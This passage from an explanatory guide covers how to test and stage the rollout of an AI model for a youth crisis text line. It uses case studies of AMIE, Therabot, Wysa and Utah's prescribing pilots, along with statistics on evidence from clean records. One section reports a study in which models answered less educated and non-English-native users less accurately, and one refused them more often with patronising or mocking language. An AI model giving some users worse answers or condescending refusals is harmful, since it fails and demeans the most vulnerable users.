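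Posing as a teenager is less useful for learning how teenagers reveal that they are in danger. In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) reviewed tests with invented young users and found that none had examined real conversations between young people and chatbots. The researchers, who work for Crisis Text Line, say that adolescents often disclose risk indirectly and a little at a time. An adult with a script may get to the point too quickly, or stay when a teenager would leave. In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, chatbots answered invented teenagers' questions about eating and weight with formulaic lists of advice and didn't ask for more context, and a real teenager might have closed the chat after the first list.

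**Healthy people imagining an illness.** Bean and colleagues' participants, who acted out written medical scenarios, left out important facts much as patients might. In most such studies, people only watch. *The Validity of Using Analogue Patients in Practitioner–Patient Communication Research* (van Vliet, van der Wall and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 34 studies in which people watched recorded consultations and imagined being the patient. These viewers' preferences mostly matched those found among real patients in other research. They were also more critical, giving an average rating of 54 out of 100, while real patients in an earlier analysis gave about 80. Patients may hesitate to criticise a doctor they depend on. Healthy volunteers could therefore be better at spotting a patronising reply than a teenager who is grateful for any answer.

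The evidence that healthy viewers agree with real patients is weaker than the review's conclusion suggests. Only two of the reviewed studies compared viewers' ratings with the satisfaction of the patients in the recordings, and only one of them found a positive relationship. In the other, the viewers were students and the patients were elderly. A newer study that the review discusses also found a correlation. However, people who watch a consultation don't have to decide what to disclose about themselves or their families, as patients do.

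Imagining an illness is especially hard when the illness affects judgement. *The Effect of an Educating versus Normalizing Approach on Treatment Motivation* used healthy students to compare two ways of talking to people with delusions. The researchers chose students partly because they are close to the usual age at which psychosis begins and are more prone to delusional ideas than most people. They acknowledge that imagining delusions can't reproduce the full distress of having them, and that patients, who often also have cognitive difficulties, might benefit from more direct instructions. If so, a developer who tested only with students could choose the wrong style. It was still reasonable to test both styles on healthy people before using either with patients.

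**People who have recovered, and carers.** In one study from van Vliet and colleagues' review, 123 breast cancer survivors and 87 healthy women watched a consultation in which the doctor either did or didn't show extra compassion. In another, 113 women who had been treated for breast cancer and 48 relatives or friends said which style of consultation they preferred. The groups largely agreed in both studies. The reviewers take such results as a sign that healthy people can put themselves in a patient's place. But survivors know how their illness turned out, so their agreement with healthy women doesn't show that either group would agree with newly diagnosed patients.

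The gap is wider for suicide, because the people who died can't take part. Former texters could still tell the charity which replies made them close the chat.

A carer may notice things that the intended user can't report, for example that a man with dementia follows whichever instruction he read last. Carers are poor stand-ins when the user has reason to hide something from them. The 15-year-old's father could describe her habits in detail, but she is in danger from him and isn't saying so.

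**Less severely affected people.** One study in the review included people at risk of heart disease as well as patients who already had it. For the charity, the equivalent would be teenagers who are worried about exams but are safe at home. They are probably its most useful stand-ins, because they write like teenagers and depend on adults. They can show whether the assistant understands their slang, but not whether it recognises when a girl who is afraid to say more hints at violence at home.

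### Adjusting for a different mix of people

Suppose the charity's assistant fails in 1% of conversations with people in low distress and 8% of conversations with people in high distress. These numbers are invented. If 90% of the stand-ins are in low distress and 10% in high distress, the test will show a failure rate of

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%.

If 40% of the teenagers who text the line are in low distress and 60% in high distress, the rate for them will be

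0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 8% = 5.2%.

The assistant is the same in both calculations, but it fails three times as often with the people it is for. The charity can correct for this without testing a single distressed teenager, provided that it knows the mix of its users. The general formula is

target rate = Σₓ (failure rate among stand-ins with traits x) × (share of intended users with traits x).

Here x is a combination of traits, such as being 14, in high distress and writing in a second language. The sum covers every combination that occurs among the intended users.

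This reweighting gives the right answer if a stand-in and an intended user with the same traits have the same chance of a failure, and if the stand-ins include every kind of intended user.

Actors can easily break the condition of equal outcomes. If an actor plays a highly distressed teenager, the charity may record "high distress" and put the result into the formula. But suppose the assistant fails with 16% of teenagers who really are in high distress, because they write less clearly than actors do. The true rate is then

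0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 16% = 10%,

although the calculation still gives 5.2%. Nothing in the actors' conversations would reveal the error.

Without full coverage, the data may say almost nothing. If the charity has no highly distressed stand-ins, it knows only that the assistant fails with 1% of the 40% of users in low distress. The failure rate for the other 60% could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from

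0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 0% = 0.4%

to

0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 100% = 60.4%.

Testing ten thousand more calm volunteers wouldn't narrow that range. The charity might reasonably believe the true figure is near the bottom, but it would have to base that belief on something other than these tests, such as what it knows about the assistant.

The charity also has to choose which traits to include. If it includes too few, it will treat different people as alike, but if it includes too many, it won't have enough stand-ins for each combination. Five ages, three levels of distress, two levels of English and two kinds of home make 60 combinations, so 300 stand-ins would provide only five people for each, even if they were spread evenly.

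Volunteers could find the mix of intended users by recording how distressed each teenager seems at the end of a chat. They should include only the teenagers who would get the assistant. If the charity offers the assistant only after a ten-minute wait, its users may differ from everyone who texts the line.

Finally, the formula counts failures but doesn't measure how much harm they do. An actor can forget a cold reply, but the same reply may do much more damage to a girl who had nobody else to ask, even if the assistant is no more likely to send it to her.

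### Users who get worse answers

Traits other than distress also matter. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three language models 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They put a short biography of the user before each question, varying the person's education, English proficiency and country of origin, and also asked the questions without a biography.

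All three models answered the questions about misconceptions less accurately when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. The differences were smaller on the science questions, where GPT-4's drop for less educated users was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell most for users with both disadvantages. Claude Opus also refused to answer these users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it had no biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found patronising or mocking language in 44% of its refusals to less educated users.

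These users got worse answers to the same questions. The study appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026, but it tested only GPT-4, the 2024 version of Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B, not newer models. It also involved no real users, and the researchers acknowledge that the biographies a language model wrote for the study may be caricatures, which could exaggerate the effect.

Some newer evidence suggests that users who write less fluent English get worse answers. For *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used a language model to translate writing requests that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese into English at different levels of fluency. They then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 models that anyone can download. For several aspects of fluency, each scored from 1 to 4, a one-point drop lowered the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale.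 By comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. A writer who is weak in several aspects could therefore lose as much answer quality as they would by using a much smaller model.

The clumsy English came from a model, though, not from real learners. The aspects included how fully the request developed its ideas, so some answers may have been worse because the request was vaguer. The study also covered only first replies to writing tasks and left out the leading commercial models that can't be downloaded. It supports testing an assistant with less fluent writers but doesn't show how much more often the charity's assistant would miss a danger.

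The choice of language matters too. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. Bias in the judge toward certain languages doesn't seem to explain this. When the researchers translated some of the answers, those translated from English into Hindi scored higher than those translated from Hindi into English.

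Stand-ins tend to come from the groups that get better answers from assistants. Students are easy to recruit, and *Video-based communication assessment for weight management counseling training in medical residents* reports that the stand-in patients recruited online were highly educated. A charity that tests its assistant on undergraduates may get a low failure rate partly because they are articulate. It should record each stand-in's education and proficiency in English, and recruit enough people who find writing difficult.

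### What drug regulators infer from adults

Drug regulators have a more developed method for a similar problem. They often know how a medicine works in adults and want to test it on as few children as possible. The *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (European Medicines Agency, 2024) explains how to use the adult evidence. ICH, an international body that writes common rules for testing medicines, produced the guideline, which took effect in the European Union in January 2025.

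The developer first compares the disease in adults and children, how the body processes the drug and how the drug affects the body, and the response to treatment. The guideline treats similarity as a matter of degree, whereas regulators used to ask only whether a disease was the same in both groups. A developer can now look for a part of the disease that is similar enough. For example, most adult heart failure has different causes from heart failure in children, but one form, dilated cardiomyopathy, is similar in both, so a developer can use adult evidence for children with that form.

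The developer then lists what remains unknown and designs studies to find it out. If the disease and the response to the drug are very similar in children and adults, it may be enough to show that a dose produces the same amount of drug in children's blood as in adults'. If there is more doubt, the developer may need to measure the benefit in a group of children, and if there is a lot of doubt, they may need to run a randomised trial. The studies in children can be smaller when the adult evidence is more relevant, but the guideline doesn't let developers skip them just because the adult results were good.

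Safety needs its own comparison. Regulators once generally considered it unacceptable to infer a drug's safety in children from data on adults. The guideline now allows this where there is good reason, but it warns of harms that can't occur in adults. For example, corticosteroids can slow a child's growth, and no trial in adults, however large, would reveal this because adults have stopped growing.

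The charity can adapt several parts of this method. It can compare the problems that adults and teenagers bring to see which are alike. A plain statement of suicidal intent may look much the same at 16 and at 26, so adults can test for it. But an adult with a dangerous parent can often leave, while a 15-year-old has to go home, so advice to "talk it over with your family" that is harmless for the adult can endanger the teenager. Like the growth problem, this harm depends on being a child.

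Response to treatment also has a counterpart in how people react to the same reply. The charity could check whether calm teenagers and calm adults respond alike to a gentle question, though if they did, that would be weaker evidence about frightened people.

A drug developer can give a child a smaller tablet and measure whether the right amount reaches the blood, but AI assistants have no good counterpart to that measurement. Counting the messages a teenager reads isn't equivalent, because one sentence may matter more than fifty others. The assistant also changes what it says in response to the user, while a tablet's contents stay the same. Drug developers have decades of knowledge about how organs mature, and nobody has comparable knowledge of how a 14-year-old's reading of a chatbot differs from an adult's. The charity therefore has less reason than a drug company to rely on a small confirming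 study.

According to the guideline, pooling data from many adults and a few children can hide differences between the two groups. The charity should therefore report results for teenagers separately, even if it has only 30 of them and 1,000 adults. The guideline also strongly recommends including adolescents in adult trials, or studying them in parallel, when the disease, the drug's effects and the response are similar enough in both groups. If developers waited for the adult programme to finish, many young people would take the drug before it had been studied in their age group. This is another reason to start supervised work with older teenagers early.

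### Advice from people with lived experience

Some developers set up an advisory panel of people who have lived with the condition. Zuromski and colleagues note that adult researchers and clinicians have mostly decided what counts as a good reply to a suicidal young person, without asking young people what they find helpful. They cite interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis. None of them had used the crisis line the chatbot suggested, and some had found the suggestion distressing. A developer who scores every mention of a helpline as a success would miss this.

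A panel of former texters could tell the charity which questions sound like an interrogation, or why someone would type "ok thanks" to a reply that hadn't helped. Members could also explain what a teenager risks by using the line. If one says her mother used to read her phone, the charity might stop the assistant from sending follow-up messages that appear on a locked screen.

But a panel can't measure how often the assistant fails. Its members have usually recovered, are willing to talk about the experience and can explain it well. They also read sample chats at their leisure and discuss them with one another, so their opinions aren't independent observations. A small panel is also likely to miss rare failures. If the assistant fails in 1% of conversations and each of 12 members has one conversation with it, the chance that none of them sees a failure is 0.99¹², or about 89%. The panel would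 therefore probably approve the assistant unanimously whether it failed in one conversation in a hundred or one in a million.

The charity can use the panel to decide what to count. The remark about the mother's phone suggests that the list of traits should have included whether anyone else reads the teenager's messages. The charity can recruit stand-ins whose parents check their phones, run a fixed set of conversations between them and the assistant, and count the failures.

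## Introducing the assistant to real users in stages

A *staged rollout* lets the charity find out how its assistant behaves with the teenagers who actually text the line, which tests with simulated teenagers and adult volunteers can't show. The assistant gets more users or less supervision only after each earlier stage has met set conditions. Each stage also needs a *stopping rule*, a condition for halting the stage that is fixed in advance. If the charity writes the rule after something has gone wrong, it will be tempted to decide that the incident doesn't count.

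### Six stages

Developers tend to loosen supervision in roughly the order below, though few go through every stage. The conditions are examples for the charity, not an official standard.

| Stage | Exposure | What it can reveal | Condition for moving on | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | None; volunteers answer, and the assistant's replies go only to a log | Whether the assistant notices danger in real messages | It flags at least as many dangerous chats as volunteers do | Its text reaches a teenager by mistake, or private messages leak |
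| Drafting | Teenagers see only replies that a volunteer has approved | How often volunteers have to correct it, and why | Serious corrections fall below a set rate, and volunteers catch planted errors | A volunteer approves a dangerous draft |
| Live supervision | Replies go straight to the teenager while a volunteer watches | How conversations develop when nobody edits them | Volunteers rarely need to step in | The assistant misses a clear danger, or volunteers step in too often |
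| Later review | Teenagers talk to the assistant alone, and staff read every chat soon afterwards | How it performs when nobody can step in | Staff find no danger that a live supervisor would have caught | A reply contributes to serious harm |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who is offered the assistant | Whether teenagers do better with it than without it | It helps by a measure chosen beforehand, without causing more harm | An independent committee sees more serious harm in one group |
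| Wider release | Everyone in the groups already tested; staff read a sample | Rare harms and slow ones | The charity tests each new group before adding it | Incidents pass a set level, which sends the assistant back a stage |

Silent running is the safest stage, but the assistant is always responding within a conversation that a volunteer has led. Suppose the volunteer asks a gentle question and the 15-year-old mentions that her father hit her. The assistant may write an excellent reply, even if she would never have told the assistant about it. The charity can learn whether the assistant recognises danger in real messages, but not whether teenagers would confide in it.

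Drafting has a milder version of this problem. When a volunteer rewrites a cold reply, the conversation goes better, which makes the assistant's next draft easier to get right. The charity should save every draft before anyone edits it, because the final transcript will make the assistant look better than it was.

Drafting may also save less time than the charity hopes. Suppose a volunteer needs two minutes to write a reply and 30 seconds to check a draft. If every draft is good, she can answer four times as many messages. If she has to rewrite half of them, the average time is

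0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × (30 + 120) = 90 seconds,

so she can answer only a third more messages than before.

Koko's experiment with GPT-3, described earlier, used drafting outside medicine. Peer supporters could send the model's drafts as they were or edit them first. Rob Morris of Koko said that people rated the assisted messages more highly than those written by humans alone, and that response times halved. He also said the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them. Morris reported these results in social media posts, not a full study, but they suggest that the charity should tell teenagers about the assistant from the start. Otherwise it will measure reactions that may change once the teenagers find out.

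The law may keep some assistants at this stage. Valley News reports that Vermont passed a law in June 2026 requiring a licensed professional to review AI-generated mental health advice before a patient receives it. Trained volunteers without a licence presumably could not do this review.

### AMIE's route to real patients

Google's medical assistant AMIE asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. Its developers trained an early version through self-play, where it practised on simulated patients, and then compared it with family doctors in text consultations with actors. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) reports that AMIE matched or exceeded the doctors in diagnostic accuracy and conversation quality. The doctors had to type, which is not how they normally see patients. In a later simulation,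 AMIE only collected information from the patient, and sent its diagnoses and plan to a supervising doctor.

The next step was a study with real patients at a large Boston clinic between April and November 2025. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 100 adults completed a chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about one complaint, then listed possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the doctor. This version ran on a general Gemini model with detailed instructions and no medical fine-tuning. The self-play results therefore support the general approach more than the system these patients used.

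The researchers started with ten patients, then paused recruitment, as planned, while staff read all the transcripts and checked that the supervision was working. They found no reason to change the procedure. The charity could easily add the same pause.

One of seven trained doctors watched each chat live through a video call in which the patient shared their screen. Patients knew the doctor was there but couldn't see them during the chat. The doctor had to interrupt if any of four things happened:

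- there was immediate concern that someone would be harmed
- the conversation with AMIE caused the patient significant distress
- the doctor saw potential for clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop

After the chat, the same doctor discussed it with the patient and corrected any errors. A different doctor received the transcript and then saw the patient at the appointment.

No chat met the criteria for stopping, but on three occasions the supervisor added something during or after the chat. Once the supervisor asked more questions to rule out an emergency, once explained when to seek emergency care, and once corrected AMIE, which had treated a past operation as still to come. A supervisor who knows there will be a discussion afterwards may let a small error pass, so the charity should count corrections as well as stops.

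The appointment was a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In surveys on 60 visits, doctors said they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before 16 of them.

Eight weeks later, other doctors used the patients' records to determine the final diagnosis for the 98 who had attended their appointments. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 cases (90%). The diagnosis was among AMIE's first three suggestions in 75% of cases and first in 56%. Independent evaluators rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

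The 90% figure may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the reference diagnosis often depended on the judgement of a doctor who might have read AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in these cases, though it was still high in the 46 that a test had confirmed.

The study also allows a rare comparison with actors. Real patients rated their experience lower than actors had in earlier studies, and fewer than half thought AMIE would keep their information confidential or seemed honest and trustworthy. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a basic limitation of simulated consultations, which fits the earlier evidence that Swedish vets also did better with actors. Actors don't disclose their own medical information, so tests with them were unlikely to show whether patients would trust AMIE with theirs.

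Halfway through, the system became slow, so the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting only a minimal loss of quality. The 100 chats without a stop therefore include about 50 with each model, and a developer who wanted evidence about Flash would have only about 50 chats.

The clinic study had no control group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's care. In February 2026, Google announced a randomised study with Included Health, an American healthcare provider. The study, which still needed ethics approval, would recruit consenting participants across the country and compare AI with standard practice in online care. In March, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) still described the larger controlled studies as forthcoming.

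### The patients AMIE did not see

The Boston study excluded pregnant patients because of restrictions from the hospital's ethics board. It excluded mental health complaints because the researchers had not validated AMIE for them in simulations. Excluding those complaints was responsible, but it meant that the clinic study did not test AMIE on them either.

*AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) covers a group that falls under both exclusions. About one in eight women has depressive symptoms around the time of pregnancy and birth, and the chatbot did not help. This is a reason not to assume that success with sore throats and back pain will extend to these women, though it is not evidence about AMIE's safety.

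Patients also had to be adults whose main language was English and who had a laptop or desktop computer. Clinic staff had already sent away anyone who needed emergency care, and AMIE didn't direct any participants to seek it. The study therefore can't show whether AMIE would recognise a real emergency.

Of the 114 patients who started a session, two had a concern that should have excluded them, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health. In both cases, the reason in the clinic's records differed from what the patient wanted to discuss. This would happen much more often on a text line, where "exam stress" may be the safest way for a teenager to begin. An assistant therefore has to recognise people it isn't meant to serve, even if the charity tries to keep them out.

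AMIE's clean record therefore provides almost no evidence about how an assistant would treat the charity's teenagers, but the charity can borrow much of the procedure. It would need to change the first stopping criterion, because immediate concern about harm is unusual in a clinic chat about a rash but is one of the main reasons people text a crisis line. Such concern should trigger a handover to a volunteer, and the stage should stop if the assistant fails to request the handover.

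### Therabot's randomised trial

Therabot's developers at Dartmouth enrolled 210 adults in a trial of the mental health app, mostly by advertising online. Participants had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The developers randomly gave 106 of them access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users daily for four weeks, and they could then use it without prompts for another four.

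The Therabot trial excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to a registry entry on Veeva, *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*. It therefore left out many of the people whom a bad reply could harm most. It did reach people outside the care system, since almost three-quarters of the Therabot group were receiving no medication or other therapy.

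Symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about weight and body image. All three groups improved significantly more than the matching controls at both four and eight weeks. Users also reported a bond with Therabot similar to the one patients report with human therapists.

Staff monitored Therabot's replies and contacted participants when necessary. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* reports that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. As in AMIE's study, problems that the initial screening was meant to exclude still came up in conversations.

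About 95% of the Therabot group used it, sending an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in total. If Therabot answered each message once, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. This rate is low, but it includes only replies that staff considered bad enough to correct, not those that were merely unhelpful.

Therabot's team was confident enough to start the trial because it had earlier rated about nine in ten replies as good. That would be a poor standard for letting people use a chatbot alone. At exactly 90%, someone who sent 260 messages would get about 26 substandard replies. The standard is easier to defend when a team is reading the replies and has had time to improve the system, as Therabot's team had.

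Supervision also has to cover the hours when people need help. Dartmouth reports that use of Therabot rose at difficult times, such as the middle of the night. Michael Heinz, who co-led the Therabot trial, concluded that a study team must be able to intervene, possibly at once. A charity whose volunteers go home at midnight should switch the assistant off overnight or pay someone to supervise it.

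Ending a trial can also affect participants. Heinz told Valley News that some users had bonded with Therabot and were disappointed when the trial ended. His team builds a formal handover into the end of each study. The charity needs one too, including for when a stopping rule takes effect without warning, so that a teenager who has confided in the assistant for three weeks doesn't just find that it has stopped answering.

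Later studies are extending Therabot to people with more complicated problems. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health describes Therabot-CALM, a version for people with cannabis use disorder who also have depression or anxiety. The researchers interview participants and adapt the app before a four-week trial, then interview them again. FindATrial's *Using a chatbot to help with anxiety and depression* lists a planned 15 participants and no control group. If the results are good, they will inform a full randomised trial. The study adds one new difficulty but still excludes people with current psychosis or a moderate to high risk of suicide, according to TrialX.

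In July 2026, Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reported that several more trials were finishing or about to start. A month later, Therabot was still available only in approved studies.

### What a waiting-list comparison can show

People often seek help when they feel worst, so many would improve without treatment. A trial can estimate how much by including a group on a waiting list. In an invented example, depression scores fall from 16 to 8 among people using a chatbot and from 16 to 13 among people waiting. The chatbot group's scores have halved, but three of the eight points would probably have gone anyway, so the trial supports an effect of only five points. Therabot's 51% is likewise the improvement within its own group, which includes any improvement that would have happened without Therabot.

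Random assignment makes it likely that something about being in the Therabot group caused the extra improvement, but it doesn't show which part did. The group also received daily prompts and knew they were getting a new treatment, and some heard from staff during a crisis. A company that released the same chatbot without the staff would be offering a treatment the trial had not tested.

The researchers themselves call for an active control, meaning a comparison group that also receives some intervention. The choice of control depends on what the developer wants to find out, and other trials offer some examples.

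A developer can test whether generative AI adds anything by comparing two versions of the same app. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a two-week trial with 160 people. About half used a version of Woebot with generative AI, and the rest used one that followed fixed rules. Neither the participants nor the researchers were supposed to know who had which version. This design removes much of the effect of expectations, which would remain if the comparison group were on a waiting list.

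Comparing a chatbot with human therapy answers a different question, and making the comparison fair can make the chatbot's use less realistic. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, a trial with young adults, made the chatbot available only at scheduled session times. Everyone therefore got help on a timetable, but the trial left out the late-night use that may be among a chatbot's main benefits and risks.

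The closest model for the charity is a British trial of the support app Wysa, described in *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*. Its participants were already waiting for therapy from the National Health Service. Two-thirds got Wysa while they waited, one-third did not, and everyone continued to receive standard care. Nobody lost a place in the queue because of the study, and the comparison matched the service's decision about whether to offer the app to people who would be waiting anyway.

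The Wysa researchers had planned seven months of recruitment but got four and a half, because approvals took longer than expected and the funding had a fixed end date. The charity could face similar delays, so it should decide beforehand what happens if money runs out during a stage. Otherwise, under pressure, it may be tempted to call the stage complete. It is safest to keep the assistant at its current level of supervision or stop it.

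### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah allows companies to test AI under temporary agreements that relax some of the state's licensing rules. In October 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

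The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the pilot to 12 months and to the services in the company's proposal. Any change to the proposal needs written approval. The company remains liable for harm and can't use its terms of service to avoid this. These conditions give the company a reason to report problems and fix them early, but they could also discourage it from reporting them.

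Treating a set number of patients is a weak condition on its own, because it can be met however badly those patients fare. Utah's pilot with Legion, whose AI renews existing psychiatric prescriptions, also requires a minimum rate of agreement between doctors and the AI. A doctor reviews the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and the agreement rate must exceed 98%, which allows at most four disagreements. Doctors review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and the rate must exceed 99%, which allows at most nine. The Utah Department of Commerce then requires monthly random checks. It makes sense to raise the required rate as supervision loosens, because a doctor can no longer catch an error before it reaches the patient.

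Legion's AI must pass a patient to a human at once if the patient asks, or if it detects suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. It can't renew antipsychotics or controlled drugs. These limits keep many hard cases away from the AI and specify what happens when a patient's case turns out to be hard.

In an older Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews nearly 200 common medicines. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a doctor must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can act alone in that class. Doctors then check a sample of about 10%. Good results with blood pressure tablets therefore don't count as evidence about asthma inhalers. The charity could apply the same rule to kinds of problem, so that a thousand good chats about exams would not justify releasing the assistant for chats about self-harm.

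In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

The charity can't copy the pass marks directly. A renewal is a yes-or-no decision, so it's clear whether a doctor and an AI agree, but two good volunteers may answer the same teenager in different words. Agreement is easier to measure for decisions, such as whether to hand over a chat. Even for those, the charity needs a separate, much stricter limit on missed danger, as in the tests with simulated users, because an assistant could miss four suicide risks and still pass Legion's first stage.

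Reviewing decisions afterwards also suits some services better than others. A doctor who questions an acne prescription the next day can usually contact the patient before the cream does much harm. Brodeur and colleagues mention a faster system at the French company Alan, where a doctor must rate each chatbot reply within 15 minutes. Even that may be too slow for the 15-year-old, who can read a bad suggestion, close the chat and go downstairs to her father in less than five minutes.

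### Evidence gathered under supervision

People behave differently when they know someone is watching (the *Hawthorne effect*), and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this may have improved AMIE's results. For example, patients may have been less likely to argue with AMIE or confront it with something they had read online. Such pressure can make a model's advice less safe, as Mittal and colleagues found with simulated users who played down their symptoms.

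At the charity, supervision could make teenagers more or less open overall. Some will say less if a volunteer is reading, and others will say more because they trust a person to help. The charity has one advantage over the clinic, because people who text a crisis line already expect a human to read their messages. They would find it unfamiliar only when the supervision is removed.

The charity can measure the difference. Once the assistant has done well under live supervision, the charity could randomly assign some chats to live supervision and others to review within the hour, tell each teenager which applies, and compare how often teenagers in each group mention something dangerous. If disclosures fall sharply without a live reader, the earlier results don't apply to unsupervised use, and the charity will have learned this while staff are still reading every chat.

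### Supervisors who stop paying attention

AMIE's supervisors mostly watched, and none of them had to stop a chat. People struggle to stay alert for an event that never happens. A volunteer who has approved 200 good drafts in a row will probably read the next one less carefully, and she may be answering other teenagers at the same time.

This can cancel out improvements in the assistant. The share of dangerous replies that reach teenagers is

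share of dangerous drafts × share of those that volunteers miss.

Suppose 1% of drafts are dangerous and volunteers miss 10% of them. Then 0.1% of the replies teenagers receive are dangerous. If a better model reduces dangerous drafts to 0.2%, but volunteers relax and miss half of them, the rate is still 0.1% (0.2% × 50%). The charity would log far fewer corrections, which would look like progress even though teenagers were no safer.

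The charity can check volunteers' attention by planting bad drafts among the real ones, with software that stops any planted draft from being sent if a volunteer approves it. If volunteers approve 10 of 50 planted drafts, they are missing about 20% of bad drafts, provided that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. The charity should tell volunteers that it runs these checks, but not when. It should use the results to shorten shifts or reduce the number of chats per person, not to blame volunteers, who may then start rejecting good drafts to be safe.

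A second person can also read a random sample of approved replies. Approval time is another useful signal, because a volunteer who approves a 90-word message in two seconds hasn't read it.

### People who volunteer and people in most need

Participants in a study usually have enough time, energy and trust to sign up. The AMIE study included about 10% of urgent visits at the Boston clinic, and its participants tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent patients. Roughly 7% of those enrolled could not finish because of problems with their devices, even though the researchers had screened out people without a suitable computer. Participants in the Therabot study had to respond to an advertisement and be willing to talk to an app.

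The charity can reduce this problem by recruiting in the queue, where its future users already are, and by letting people take part on the phones they normally use. It should record, without names, how the teenagers who decline differ from those who accept. If most of those who decline have just mentioned trouble at home, good results among those who accept are weak evidence about the teenagers the charity worries about most.

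A stage can also succeed because it included no hard cases. Early stages ought to begin with people who are less likely to come to harm, but good results with those people don't justify releasing the assistant to everyone. The charity should therefore keep a list of the groups each stage left out, and exclude them from the next stage too unless it has tested the assistant with them separately.

Developers can then admit riskier groups one at a time. An Australian trial of a non-AI online self-help programme for suicidal thoughts shows that researchers can do this even with very vulnerable people. *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Help Program for Suicidal Thinking* reports that an earlier trial had limited how severe participants' suicidal thoughts and depression could be. The Australian trial removed those limits but still excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past month or had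 ever been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder.

The charity might begin with 16- and 17-year-olds who are worried about school, then add younger teenagers, then those with persistent low mood, and later those who have harmed themselves. With each new group, volunteers would again start by approving every draft. The assistant could move through the stages faster if a group's conversations resemble those it has already handled, but it should not skip the early stages.

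This plan depends on the charity knowing which group a teenager belongs to, and often it won't know. The 15-year-old would come in as someone worried about an exam, even though her father had hit her. The assistant therefore has to be able to hand over teenagers from groups it isn't ready for from the first day. The charity should test these handovers at every stage, including with volunteers who pose as students with exam trouble and mention violence only after several messages.

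Admitting groups in this order also means that the teenagers in most danger get the assistant last. This would be unfair if they had no other help, but they would still have the volunteers, who will have more time for them if the assistant handles enough chats about exams. The charity may even decide never to let the assistant counsel suicidal teenagers by itself, as long as the assistant reliably recognises them and a volunteer is there to answer.

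## Calculating how much evidence each stage gives

If the charity's assistant seriously harmed one teenager in every 10,000 conversations, the first 100 conversations would almost certainly pass without an incident, just as they would with an assistant that never harmed anyone. The size of a stage limits what it can show, and the charity can calculate that limit before recruiting anybody.

### A record with no harm in it

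Let p be the true chance that a conversation causes serious harm. If the conversations are independent, the chance that n in a row cause no serious harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 conversations cause no serious harm, which is also the chance of missing a 1% fault in 100 synthetic dialogues.

Setting the chance of a clean record to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with one:

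(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Doctors call it the *rule of three*. After 100 clean conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 500 it could be as high as 0.6%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean conversations.

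*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published reports on keyhole surgery, one of which called its operation "the method of choice". None of the reports mentioned a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the true rate could still have been as high as 0.4% in a large series or 12% in a small one.

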